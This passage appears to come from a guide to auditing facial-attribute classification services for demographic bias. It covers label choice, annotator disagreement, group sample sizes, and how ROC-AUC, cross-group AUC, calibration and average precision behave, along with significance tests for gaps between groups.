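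The adjustment changed 88 of 126 results, and in 84 of these it made a finding of "no difference" more likely. Lafargue and colleagues acknowledge this tendency, explaining that too many false alarms would discourage people from using the test. But random swapping doesn't correct the program's errors. In the example with 500 people per group, where a true gap of 10 points already appears as 8, swapping would shrink it further, to 6.4. A difference that remains after swapping is more convincing, but a finding of no difference is weak evidence of equal treatment. With only 800 photographs, an auditor can avoid the problem by using self-declared labels or paying people to label every face.

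### Objections to ethnic categories

Some researchers object to ethnic labels even when the labels are consistent. Gustafson and colleagues left race out of FACET because it isn't visually salient, using it can make bias worse, and misclassification can cause distress. They recorded skin tone instead, on the ten-step Monk scale. Xiang and colleagues object to guessing ethnicity from photographs, which they say can entrench stereotypes. They asked about ancestry because racial categories differ between countries.

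Kärkkäinen and Joo reply that skin colour is a poor substitute because it changes with the lighting, varies widely within each group, and doesn't separate East Asian from White faces. An audit by skin tone alone could miss a service that scores smiles poorly on East Asian faces. Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues concede that four ethnic categories are coarse, but argue that an audit needs some categories and that auditors should choose a scheme partly by how consistently it can be applied. When they tested a scheme based on skin colour, photographs of the same person often landed in different categories.

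Recording both skin tone and ancestry may be best. Across eight computer-vision tasks, such as finding faces in a picture, Xiang and colleagues found much larger disparities between groups defined by both than between groups defined by either alone. Part of this difference could be chance, since results for smaller groups vary more, but the finding is still a good reason not to treat one as a stand-in for the other.

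### Facts, judgements and opinions

Concept labels differ in how much judgement they require from the annotator. "Eyeglasses" describes something visible, so two careful people should nearly always agree on it. "Smiling" is easy to judge on most faces, but people can disagree about a slight curl of the lips. "Attractive" records the annotator's opinion.

When a label is an opinion, it matters whose opinion it is. The University of Colorado's *Face Perception* notes that large samples of participants rated the Chicago faces, so no single person's taste decides the average. To compute a ROC-AUC, the auditor still has to choose an average rating above which a face counts as attractive. CelebA already labels each face as attractive or not, but there is little record of whose opinion that was. Gustafson and colleagues call labels like "attractive" and "chubby" subjective and potentially harmful.

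Park and He examined which traits are associated with CelebA's "Attractive" label. They sorted the other 39 labels into seven bundles according to how strongly the labels go together. One bundle combines youth with makeup, jewellery and smiling. Another combines grey hair, baldness, facial hair, a double chin, eyeglasses and neckties. They assigned each photograph to the bundle with the largest share of its labels present in that photograph. They then used logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how the chance of being labelled "Attractive" differs by bundle and sex.

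| Bundle | Women labelled "Attractive" | Men labelled "Attractive" |
|---|---|---|
| Youth, makeup, smiling | 74.7% | 28.4% |
| Ageing, facial hair, neckties | 5.9% | 9.9% |

Women are labelled attractive more often than men in every bundle except the ageing one, so an auditor who compared overall rates would conclude that the label favours women. But moving from the youthful bundle to the ageing one divides a woman's odds of being labelled attractive by about 47 and a man's by about 3.6. The factor for women is 13 times the factor for men (95% confidence interval 6 to 28).

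The interval is wide because the ageing bundle contains few women, as expected when its labels include goatees, sideburns and "Male" itself. Park and He repeated the analysis without using "Male" to form the bundles. The pattern held, but only 255 of the 21,030 photographs in the corresponding bundle were of women. The men and women in a bundle may also look quite different, since a man could be there for his grey beard and a woman for her eyeglasses and double chin. The result fits a double standard, as Park and He put it, but doesn't prove that annotators would have judged the same face differently if they had thought it belonged to the other sex.

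A model that predicted the "Attractive" label from the other labels reached a ROC-AUC of 0.88. In separate models for each sex, smiling generally raised the prediction for women and lowered it for men, while being chubby lowered it only for women.

Park and He's findings affect anyone who uses CelebA to test a commercial service, although they didn't test one themselves. A service could achieve a high ROC-AUC for both sexes by reproducing the annotators' double standard. A service that rated older women more generously than the annotators did would disagree with the labels more often and could look less accurate for women.

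### Matching definitions and using several annotators

Even a factual label can cause a false disparity if it is defined differently from the service's concept. FACET's eyewear label covers both eyeglasses and sunglasses. Suppose a service's "eyeglasses" concept covers only clear lenses and is always right. If 100 men and 100 women are labelled as wearing eyewear, and 10 of the men and 40 of the women have sunglasses, the service will appear to detect 90% of the men's glasses and 60% of the women's.

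Beards need similar care. CelebA has a "No Beard" label, which the auditor has to reverse, and separate labels for goatees, moustaches, sideburns and stubble. Before labelling, the auditor should read the company's definition of each concept and decide how to label borderline cases. If there is no definition, sending the service a few dozen photographs of people with stubble or goatees will help show which kinds of facial hair score as beards. These photographs shouldn't go into the test set, because the auditor has used their scores to set the labelling rules.

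Having several annotators reduces careless mistakes. If each one is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time. Adding annotators doesn't correct a prejudice they share. If most people tend to see anger in Black faces, more annotators will make the wrong label more likely. Recruiting annotators from different backgrounds and keeping every individual answer may help. Xiang and colleagues publish an anonymous identifier for each annotator, with the age, pronouns and ancestry of those who agreed to share them.

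The auditor should report how often annotators agreed in each group. In FHIBE, annotators at the same company agreed on more than 80% of attribute labels, but annotators at different companies agreed on only 70%. If agreement is lower for one group, its concept labels probably contain more mistakes, and random mistakes pull ROC-AUC towards 0.5 even when the service works equally well for every group. Dropping the disputed faces makes the test easier, especially for the group with the most disputes, so the auditor should report results with and without them.

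### How crossing attributes shrinks the groups

Kärkkäinen and Joo balanced FairFace by race, but not by race, age and sex together. Krug and Stober (2025), in *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, split FairFace's 86,744 training images by seven races, nine age bands and two sexes, which gives 126 groups. The groups average 688 images, but the largest, White women aged 20 to 29, has 2,972 and the smallest, Middle Eastern women over 70, has 22. If one person in ten in each group wears eyeglasses, the largest group has about 297 positives for "eyeglasses" and the smallest has about two.

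FHIBE's groups are even smaller. Grouping its images by pronouns and age gives 23 groups, with a median of 23 images each. Adding detailed ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images each. Its main participants contributed six images each on average, so nine images may come from only one or two people.

It is therefore safer to choose the groups first and then work out how many faces they require. For a concept with a prevalence of 5%, the auditor needs about 2,000 photographs per group to find 100 positives, or 8,000 photographs for the four groups in the earlier example. With 126 groups, the auditor would need 252,000, more than twice as many as FairFace contains. If a group is still too small, the auditor can merge age bands or treat the group's cells as sparse.

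### Photographs the company may have trained on

A company may have trained its classifier on the auditor's test images, and in a black-box audit the auditor cannot check this directly. CelebA has long been a standard dataset for training facial classifiers, and FairFace's image licences allow commercial use. A model trained on CelebA may have learned to reproduce its labels, including the mistakes. It would then score better on CelebA than on customers' photographs, and the audit might miss a disparity that affects customers.

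FHIBE is less likely to have been in a commercial model's training data, because Sony published it only in 2025 and its terms forbid training on it except to develop methods for detecting or reducing bias. But participants could submit photographs taken as early as 2011, and some of those may already have been online when a company was collecting training data.

The auditor can test the service on a few hundred new photographs that have never been on the internet, labelled in the same way. If the service does much better on the public collection, it may have been trained on those images. The gap could also arise because the new photographs are harder, so they should match the public ones as closely as possible in lighting, pose and resolution.

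## ROC-AUC for each group and what it leaves out

With a score and a ground-truth label for every photograph, the auditor can compute a ROC-AUC for each combination of group and concept. This measures how reliably the service ranks a group's positives above its negatives. It doesn't measure whether the same score means the same thing in two groups, so a service can have a perfect ROC-AUC in both and still make all its mistakes in one of them when both share a single threshold.

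### The curve and the pairs

At any threshold, a group's true positive rate is the share of its positives that score above the threshold, and its false positive rate is the share of its negatives that do. Both rates rise from 0 to 1 as the threshold drops from the top of the scale to the bottom. The group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate across these thresholds, and ROC-AUC is the area under the curve. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) contrasts these rates with the acceptance rate, the share of all a group's images that score above the threshold. Adding more smiling faces of the same kind raises the acceptance rate but leaves the other two rates unchanged.

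One group in the earlier invented scores has positives at 0.40, 0.80, 0.80 and 1.00 and negatives at 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.85. As the threshold drops below 1.00, the true positive rate rises to 1/4. Below 0.85, the false positive rate also rises to 1/4. The true positive rate reaches 1 below 0.40, and the false positive rate reaches 1 below 0.05. The area under this curve consists of a rectangle 1/4 wide and 1/4 high and another 3/4 wide and 1 high, for a total of 0.8125.

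Counting pairs gives the same number. With m positives and n negatives,

ROC-AUC = (W + ½T) / (m × n)

where W is the number of pairs in which the positive scores higher and T is the number of ties. Here there are 16 pairs. The positive at 1.00 outscores all four negatives and the other three outscore three each, so the result is 13/16 = 0.8125. The two methods agree because, as McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, ROC-AUC equals 1 minus the average false positive rate when the threshold sits at each positive's score in turn. In the example those rates are 0, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/4, and their average is 0.1875.

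The numerator, W + ½T, is the Mann-Whitney U statistic, which statisticians use to test whether one set of numbers tends to be larger than another. It can be computed without listing any pairs. The auditor ranks all the scores from lowest to highest, gives tied scores their average rank, and adds up the positives' ranks to get R. Then

U = R − m(m + 1)/2

In the example, the positives have ranks 4, 5.5, 5.5 and 8, so U = 23 − 10 = 13. Either method is instant for 800 photographs. In a collection the size of CelebA, a concept present in half the images would give about 10 billion pairs, so ranking is far quicker.

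ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so auditors can directly compare a service that scores from 0 to 100 with one that scores from 0 to 1.

### Two perfect groups and one threshold

The difference in ROC-AUC between two groups can miss disparities at individual thresholds, as two groups of six invented faces show. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) make this difference the target of a black-box audit in *Audit Me If You Can*. They argue that it suits services that return scores because it captures disparities across all possible thresholds, which overstates what it measures.

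| Group | Positives | Negatives | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.35, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.00 |

The two groups have the same ROC-AUC, but a customer who uses a threshold of 0.65 for everyone will find every smile in group A and none in group B. Lower thresholds find more smiles in group B but produce more false positives in group A.

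| Threshold | A: positives found | A: false positives | B: positives found | B: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.42 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.30 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

No single threshold classifies all twelve faces correctly. It would have to be at least 0.60 to exclude group A's highest-scoring negative and below 0.45 to include group B's lowest-scoring positive. The within-group ROC-AUC figures show only that each group can be classified perfectly with its own threshold.

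Cross-group AUC detects the problem. In the nine pairs that match a group B positive with a group A negative, each positive scores higher than the negatives at 0.40 and 0.20 but lower than the one at 0.60, so the AUC is 6/9, or 0.67. Group A's positives score higher than group B's negatives in all nine pairs, which gives an AUC of 1.00. A photo search that sorted all twelve faces by smile score would rank one unsmiling face from group A above every smiling face from group B.

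Hartmann and colleagues also propose a way to audit with fewer requests. They train stand-in models to fit the scores collected so far, then send the service the items on which those models' predictions differ most. On a comment classifier they had deliberately biased, they got within 0.02 of the true ROC-AUC difference after an average of 144 requests, compared with 5,956 for ordinary stratified sampling. The same method needed 340 requests instead of 1,748 on GPT-4.1-mini, which predicted people's occupations from short biographies. The method assumes that the auditor already has labels for everything in the pool. In an audit of faces, the labels usually cost more than the requests, so the saving would be small.

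### Measuring the shift between groups

Kallus and Zhou compute the cross-group AUC in both directions and subtract one from the other. In the example, the difference is 0.33 in group A's favour. They tested this on records of US defendants, training a model to rank people who did not reoffend above people who reoffended violently. The ROC-AUC was 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for white defendants, so by that measure the model looked slightly better for Black defendants. But it ranked Black defendants who did not reoffend as safer than white reoffenders only 60% of the time. It ranked white defendants who did not reoffend as safer than Black reoffenders 81% of the time.

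Two further comparisons help locate a gap like this. Kallus and Zhou first compared each group's positives with everyone's negatives and got AUCs of 0.698 for Black defendants and 0.781 for white defendants. They then compared everyone's positives with each group's negatives and got 0.766 and 0.641. The second gap is larger, so more of the disparity came from white reoffenders whom the model rated as too safe. An auditor of smile scores can use the same comparisons to see whether a gap comes mainly from one group's smiling faces or from another's unsmiling ones.

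A single ROC-AUC for the whole test set cannot replace the within-group and cross-group values. Kallus and Zhou prove that it is a weighted average of all of them. The weight of each value is the share of all positives that come from the group supplying its positives, multiplied by the share of all negatives that come from the group supplying its negatives. With equal groups, the example gives (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.67)/4 = 0.92. If group B supplied only a tenth of the positives and a tenth of the negatives, the overall figure would be 0.97, and few readers would suspect a disparity.

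A cross-group gap can be easy to remove in theory. Adding 0.20 to every score in group B puts all six positives above all six negatives without changing either group's own ROC-AUC. Kallus and Zhou did something similar with the defendants' scores, adjusting one group's scale until the two cross-group values were 0.724 and 0.716. They did this to show how much distortion it takes, and they note that the law often requires the same threshold for everyone. To do it for smile scores, a company would first have to guess each person's group from the photograph.

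Borkan and colleagues compare each group with everyone outside it, whom they call the background. They report three values, shown here with B as the group and A as the background.

| Name | Positives from | Negatives from | In the example | A low value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | B | B | 1.00 | poor ranking within B |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | A | B | 1.00 | false positives in B |
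| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | B | A | 0.67 | false negatives in B |

With only two groups, the last two values are the same as the two cross-group AUCs. With four groups, comparing every pair takes twelve cross-group values for each concept, while comparing each group with the background takes eight. But the background is a mixture of groups, so if most of the test set is white, each non-white group's result is largely a comparison with white faces.

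Cross-group AUC still misses a shift that is too small to put any faces in the wrong order. For this, Borkan and colleagues compare positives with positives:

average equality gap = ½ − P(a background positive scores higher than a positive from the group)

Positives and negatives each have their own gap. Each gap runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means that neither of the two sets being compared tends to score higher. In the example, every positive in group A outscores every positive in group B, so the gap for positives is −0.50. The gap for negatives is −0.33.

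Borkan and colleagues simulated several kinds of difference to see which measures would register them.

| Simulated difference | Subgroup AUC | BPSN and BNSP AUC | Gap for positives and negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small upward shift | 1.00 | 0.99 and 1.00 | 0.42 and 0.42 |
| Large upward shift | 1.00 | 0.76 and 1.00 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Poor ranking within the group | 0.93 | 0.99 and 0.99 | −0.48 and 0.48 |
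| Wider spread of scores, no overlap | 1.00 | 1.00 and 1.00 | −0.02 and 0.02 |

None of the measures reflects the difference in the last row. If one group's smiling faces all score close to 0.80 and another's range from 0.65 to 0.95, a customer who sets a threshold of 0.75 will miss smiling faces only in the second group.

One measure can also show that a company has nearly fixed a problem while another shows little change. In tests by Borkan and colleagues, the BPSN AUC for comments containing "homosexual" rose from 0.43 in one version of the toxicity classifier to 0.91 in a later one, but the average equality gap for harmless comments fell only from 0.50 to 0.45. The later version still scored harmless comments with that word well above other harmless comments, though seldom above toxic ones. Whether that matters depends on how customers use the scores.

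### Error rates at the vendor's threshold

For a customer who applies a threshold, the most direct measures are each group's false negative and false positive rates at that threshold. The auditor should report these rates at the vendor's default threshold and at any other the vendor's documentation recommends. It also helps to report them at a few thresholds on either side, because the group with more errors can change with the threshold, as it does between 0.65 and 0.42 in the example.

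In *meval*, a paper on software for comparing groups, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) trained a model on chest X-rays and tested it on 1,757 images from five racial groups. One of its labels was "no finding", meaning a healthy chest. At a single threshold, the share of ill patients whom the model wrongly labeled "no finding" differed significantly between groups, but the ROC-AUC did not. White and Black patients had similar ROC curves, but the shared threshold fell at a different point on each. An audit that reported only ROC-AUC would have missed this difference in error rates.

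An auditor without ground truth can't calculate error rates but can still compare the groups' whole score distributions. *Fairness Explainability using Optimal Transport with Applications in Image Classification* (Ratz, Hu and Charpentier, 2023) does this with CelebA, using the largest difference between groups in the share of images at or below any one score. For groups A and B, this difference is two thirds, at a score of 0.55. Like a gap in average scores, it can reflect a real difference in how common the concept is in each group.

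### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of positives, so that about 70% of the faces scoring about 0.7 are smiling. If this holds in each group, a customer can read the score as a probability without knowing which group the person belongs to. In the example, calibration within groups fails badly. Among the faces that score between 0.40 and 0.60, neither of the two in group A is smiling, while all three in group B are.

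Calibration depends on prevalence, so the auditor has to test it on photographs with a realistic mix of smiling and non-smiling faces. Suppose a service is calibrated for customers whose pictures are 50% smiling, so that a score of 0.8 means the odds of a smile are 4 to 1. In a test set where only 10% of faces are smiling, those odds fall to 4 to 9, and only 31% of the faces scoring 0.8 are smiling. The service would look overconfident. If the auditor had collected 50% smiling faces for one group and 10% for another, it would also look biased. Some scores are not meant as probabilities, and the vendor's documentation may say so.

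The usual summary of calibration is expected calibration error, which sorts images into bins by score, compares the average score in each bin with the share of positives in that bin, and averages the differences. Sutariya and Petersen warn that its value changes with the number of images even when calibration is the same, so a small group can look worse calibrated than a large one just because it is small. They use a version that corrects for this.

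A well-calibrated score can produce unequal error rates across groups. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) takes an example from Grant (2023), in which 90% of professional thieves and 10% of amateurs reoffend. Group 1 has 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, and group 2 has 10 professionals and 100 amateurs. If the score gives everyone the correct probability of reoffending and the threshold is 0.5, group 1 has a false positive rate of 53% and a false negative rate of 1%. Group 2 has a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 53%.

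For the same people, the ROC-AUC is 0.73 in both groups. The cross-group AUC is 0.99 for group 1's positives against group 2's negatives, and 0.47 for group 2's positives against group 1's negatives. The scores are as accurate as possible given the information they are based on, so a large cross-group gap doesn't prove that a score is faulty. Kallus and Zhou similarly argue that when prevalence differs, calling the gap unfair is a judgement about which people should be compared.

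According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), two groups can't have the same precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct), false positive rate and false negative rate unless their prevalence is equal or the classifier is perfect. A good service can be nearly perfect at detecting eyeglasses, which are almost always easy to see, so the conflict between these measures nearly disappears. The conflict is more serious for "angry", because many pictures are ambiguous.

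When the measures conflict, the choice between them depends on how the model is used. For a filter that removes flagged pictures, the audit should compare false positive rates, because the harm comes from wrongly removing pictures, while for a photo search it should compare false negative rates, because those errors leave people out of the results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends calibration when one reader sets the same threshold for everyone, as a doctor might with a clinical score.

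| What the auditor wants to know | Measure | Groups A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Does the service rank faces equally well within each group? | ROC-AUC for each group | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| If both groups share one ranking, whose positives fall below the other's negatives? | Cross-group AUC | B's positives 0.67, A's positives 1.00 |
| Do smiling faces in one group tend to score higher than smiling faces in the other? | Average equality gap | −0.50 for B |
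| How many mistakes does a customer get? | Error rates at the customer's threshold | At 0.65, all of B's smiles missed and none of A's |
| Can a customer read the score as a probability? | Calibration in each group | At about 0.5, nobody in A is smiling and everybody in B is |

### Average precision and prevalence

Many papers on image classifiers report average precision instead of ROC-AUC. To compute average precision, the auditor sets the threshold at each positive's score in turn and averages the resulting precisions. The earlier group of eight faces has precisions of 1, 3/4, 3/4 and 4/5, so its average precision is 0.83.

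Suppose another group has the same four positives and ten copies of each negative. The service is just as good at telling smiling faces from unsmiling ones, and the ROC-AUC is still 0.81, because the number of correctly ordered pairs and the total number of pairs have both grown tenfold. But ten negatives now score 0.85 instead of one, so the precisions drop to 1, 3/13, 3/13 and 4/14, and the average precision drops to 0.44. An auditor who compared the two groups on average precision would report a disparity of 0.39 that came entirely from the make-up of the test set.

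The reason is visible in the formula for precision. With prevalence α, true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR,

precision = α·TPR / (α·TPR + (1 − α)·FPR)

A service with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1 has a precision of 0.89 at a prevalence of 50% and 0.47 at 10%. Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, also depends on prevalence. When Sutariya and Petersen tested a skin-cancer model, they found significant differences between patient groups in accuracy but not in ROC-AUC. The differences in accuracy seemed to arise mainly because the disease was more common in some groups.

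### What Hall and colleagues found

The clearest demonstration in image classification is *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers* (Hall, Chern and colleagues, 2023). The team, at Meta, tested whether CLIP, a 2021 model that scores how well a phrase matches an image, recognised objects equally well in pictures of men and of women. They also examined how much the answer depended on the way they measured it.

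The researchers used two public collections, Visual Genome with 108,000 images and COCO with 123,000, and left out COCO images that were also in Visual Genome. Neither collection has labels for sex, so they assigned each image to "man" or "woman" from words in its object labels or captions, such as "boy" or "bride", and dropped images with words for both. For each concept, they averaged CLIP's scores over 80 phrasings, such as "a photo of my [object]". They kept concepts with at least 50 images in each group, which left 364 concepts for Visual Genome and 72 for COCO.

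They then tightened the rules for assigning groups in Visual Genome. They first required the box around a person to be at least 600 pixels in size, then tried requiring it to fill at least 5% of the picture instead. Next, they dropped words for parents and children, because annotators had often used "mother" and "child" for pairs of animals. Finally, they fixed the ratio of positives to negatives at 1 to 5 for every concept in both groups. They drew each sample 250 times to see how much the results varied.

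The fixed ratio had a large effect on average precision because unequal prevalence had been creating some disparities and hiding another. CLIP had seemed better at recognising umbrellas, dresses and hair in pictures of women, but these gaps shrank or disappeared, and the gaps for earrings and one kind of helmet reversed. Averaged over all concepts, the original method showed no significant difference between the groups in either collection, while the fixed ratio showed that CLIP did better on pictures of men in both.

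True and false positive rates changed much less when the team fixed the ratio, as expected from how they are calculated. These rates were more sensitive than average precision to the rules for assigning groups. The team traced this to the threshold, which they had chosen separately for each concept and each version of the test using a fifth of the images. Changing the images in the test changed the threshold, which changed the error rates. A commercial service with a fixed default threshold avoids this problem.

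In a second study, the team tested two other models on Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world, using a ratio of 1 to 4. Gaps between continents tended to shrink for both models. For some objects, such as bookcases, which model had the larger gap depended on the method.

Hall and colleagues recommend either comparing true and false positive rates or fixing the ratio when using average precision. Fixing the ratio requires discarding images, and it controls only how common each concept is, not which concepts appear together. If men in ties usually also wear suits and women in ties usually don't, the model may still recognise "tie" more easily in images of men. Hall and colleagues discuss ROC-AUC, which needs no fixed ratio, but don't report it. CLIP is old by now, so its particular gaps are weak evidence about current services, but prevalence affects average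 precision arithmetically, whatever the model.

### Later work on the choice of measure

Hall and colleagues showed that average precision can mislead someone comparing groups, and McDermott and colleagues showed that it can also mislead someone choosing between models. McDermott and colleagues proved that correcting two neighbouring scores in the wrong order raises ROC-AUC by the same amount wherever the pair is in the ranking, but raises average precision more if the pair is near the top. A group with higher prevalence tends to have more of its images near the top, so choosing models by average precision tends to favour improvements for that group.

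In a simulation, one group had a prevalence of 5% and the other 1%. Adjusting the scores step by step to raise average precision helped the 5% group far more, and in one version the 1% group's ROC-AUC fell. Adjusting them to raise ROC-AUC instead improved both groups together. Results on four real datasets, including income and hospital records, matched the theory where prevalence differed more between the two groups and were mixed where it was similar. The formal proof covers an extreme case, in which one group's prevalence approaches zero, so the size of the effect in an ordinary product is uncertain.

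Average precision is still useful because ROC-AUC counts every misordered pair equally, including pairs too far down the ranking for any customer to look at. Suppose only 1% of photographs show a beard, and the service flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. These rates lie on a good ROC curve, but only 15% of the flagged photographs will show a beard. A customer who pays staff to check flagged photographs needs to know this. The auditor can measure the true and false positive rates in each group, then calculate precision using the customer's own prevalence, so that the make-up of the test set doesn't affect the comparison.

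Sutariya and Petersen offer another remedy, the precision-recall-gain curve, which rescales precision and the true positive rate to account for prevalence. The rescaled precision simplifies to 1 − FPR/TPR, which doesn't contain prevalence. The rescaled true positive rate still does, so the area under the curve can differ between groups that the service ranks equally well. Sutariya and Petersen also found that the area is often undefined for small groups with few positives. ROC-AUC is the simpler choice for most audits.

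ROC-AUC is independent of prevalence only if each group's positives and negatives are equally hard to classify. If one group's smiles are mostly broad grins and another's are mostly faint, the ROC-AUCs will differ even if the service treats identical expressions identically. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues more generally that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data reflect real differences between them, and recommends explicitly stating the assumed causes of those differences.

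### How wrong labels lower ROC-AUC

Errors in the ground-truth labels affect all of these measures. If the errors are unrelated to the score, their effect on ROC-AUC follows a simple formula. Let a be the share of labelled positives that are really negatives, and b the share of labelled negatives that are really positives. When one image is drawn from each labelled group, either label can be right or wrong, so there are four possible combinations.

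| The pair drawn | Probability | Chance that the labelled positive scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels right | (1 − a)(1 − b) | true ROC-AUC |
| Both labels wrong | ab | 1 − true ROC-AUC |
| Only the positive label wrong | a(1 − b) | ½ |
| Only the negative label wrong | (1 − a)b | ½ |

In the last two rows both images are really of the same kind, so each is equally likely to score higher. Multiplying across and adding up gives

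observed = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(true − 0.5)

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues studied this kind of mislabelling in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015). The formula also follows from a more general result that Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019). Both papers are about training models on bad labels, but the same relationship applies to testing models on them.

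Suppose the true ROC-AUC is 0.95 for two groups, but a + b is 0.05 for the first and 0.20 for the second, perhaps because annotators found the second group's expressions harder to read. The auditor will observe 0.9275 for the first group and 0.86 for the second, and so will measure a gap of nearly 0.07 even though the service works equally well on both.

Labelling mistakes can make the measured ROC-AUC depend on prevalence. The shares a and b are the fractions of labelled positives and labelled negatives that are wrong, so they depend on prevalence as well as the annotators' error rate. Suppose annotators mislabel 5% of smiling faces and 5% of non-smiling faces, and the true ROC-AUC is 0.95 in both groups. In a group where 50% of faces are smiling, a and b are both 0.05, and the measured ROC-AUC is 0.905. In a group where 10% are smiling, the few real positives are mixed with mislabelled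 images from a much larger number of negatives. Then a is 0.32, b is less than 0.01, and the measured ROC-AUC is 0.80. The measured gap is 0.10 even though the service and the annotators treat both groups alike. For a rare concept, it is therefore worth checking every labelled positive a second time.

The auditor can estimate a and b by carefully relabelling a random sample from each pile, then reverse the formula:

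true = 0.5 + (observed − 0.5) / (1 − a − b)

If relabelling shows that 12% of a group's labelled positives and 8% of its labelled negatives are wrong, an observed ROC-AUC of 0.86 becomes 0.95 after correction. The correction magnifies chance variation as well as the signal, and small samples give only rough estimates of these error rates. The auditor should therefore publish both the corrected and uncorrected figures.

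Label mistakes are often related to the score, because a face that is hard for people to label may also be hard for the service to score. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan prove in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that, for a broad class of mistakes that depend on the image, a method that learns the best possible ranking from mislabelled data also learns the best ranking for the true labels. That is reassuring for people who train models, but an auditor can't use it to work out how far a measured ROC-AUC is from the true one.

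Labeling errors can also raise the observed ROC-AUC. Suppose the positives score 0.30, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90 and the negatives score 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70, which gives a true ROC-AUC of 0.94. The positive at 0.30 is a faint smile. If the annotators miss it and label the face as unsmiling, the observed ROC-AUC rises to 1.00. The correction would then push the estimate above 1, a sign that the labeling errors were not independent of the score.

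## Testing whether a difference is more than chance

A test set contains only some of the faces that customers might send, and a different set would give slightly different ROC-AUCs. Two groups can therefore show a gap even if the service ranks their faces equally well. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one.

For groups A and B, the null hypothesis is

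H₀: AUC(A) = AUC(B)

where each AUC is the value the auditor would get from unlimited photographs of that group, collected and labelled in the same way. Auditors usually call a gap significant if its p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large under H₀, is below 0.05. The tests in this section don't allow for mislabelled faces or missing scores. If those cause the gap, adding more photographs of the same kind will only make it look more significant.

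### The standard error of a ROC-AUC

The standard error is the typical amount by which an estimate would vary from one test set to another. With 50 positives and 50 negatives there are 2,500 pairs, but these aren't 2,500 separate pieces of evidence, because each face appears in 50 of them. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula that allows for the overlap:

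SE² = [θ(1 − θ) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (m × n)

Here θ is the ROC-AUC, m the number of positives and n the number of negatives. Q₁ is the probability that two randomly chosen positives both outscore one negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one positive outscores two negatives. The auditor can count both from the data or use an approximation:

Q₁ = θ / (2 − θ)  and  Q₂ = 2θ² / (1 + θ)

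The approximation assumes that the scores follow exponential distributions. Hanley and McNeil tried other distributions and found that the standard error barely changed.

Suppose each group has 50 positives and 50 negatives.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Q₁ | 0.818 | 0.739 |
| Q₂ | 0.853 | 0.781 |
| SE² | 0.00103 | 0.00153 |
| Standard error | 0.032 | 0.039 |

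The groups contain different people, so the squared standard errors add up. The standard error of the gap is √(0.00103 + 0.00153) = 0.0506, and

z = 0.05 / 0.0506 = 0.99

With a p-value of 0.32, this gap is not significant at the 5% level, which requires a z of at least 1.96 in either direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.15, so the service may rank group B's faces much worse than group A's, or slightly better.

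The same gap of 0.05 can be significant in another audit. In the table of 800 photographs, "smiling" had a ROC-AUC of 0.92 for Black women and 0.97 for white women. Those groups have 200 images each, and ROC-AUCs close to 1 vary less from sample to sample, so the standard error of the gap is 0.022. That gives a z of 2.26 and a p-value of 0.024.

### How many photographs to collect

Before collecting photographs, the auditor can work out how many would give a good chance of detecting a gap of a given size. That chance is called the power of the test, and 80% is a common target. Hanley and McNeil's formula for the number of positives, with an equal number of negatives, in each group is

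n = [(z₁√(2V₁) + z₂√(V₁ + V₂)) / δ]²

where δ is the gap to detect and V = Q₁ + Q₂ − 2θ² for each group. For ROC-AUCs of 0.85 and 0.90, V₁ is 0.075 and V₂ is 0.051. A power of 80% corresponds to z₂ = 0.84. With z₁ = 1.645, the formula gives the 350 positives and 350 negatives per group in Hanley and McNeil's own table.

Those figures are for a one-sided test, which is appropriate only if the auditor said in advance which group would do worse and would ignore a gap in the other direction. Most audits should use a two-sided test, with z₁ = 1.96. That raises the required sample to about 450 positives and 450 negatives per group, or 3,600 photographs for four groups. The example above had 100 photographs per group, far too few to detect a gap of 0.05 reliably.

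Adding negatives is a poor substitute for finding positives. If only 10% of each group's photographs are positive, the same calculation requires about 360 positives and 3,300 negatives per group. The nearly 3,000 extra negatives reduce the number of positives needed by only about 90.

### DeLong's method

*Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) introduced the method that most statistical software now uses for this comparison. The method estimates the standard error from the scores without assuming they follow a particular distribution.

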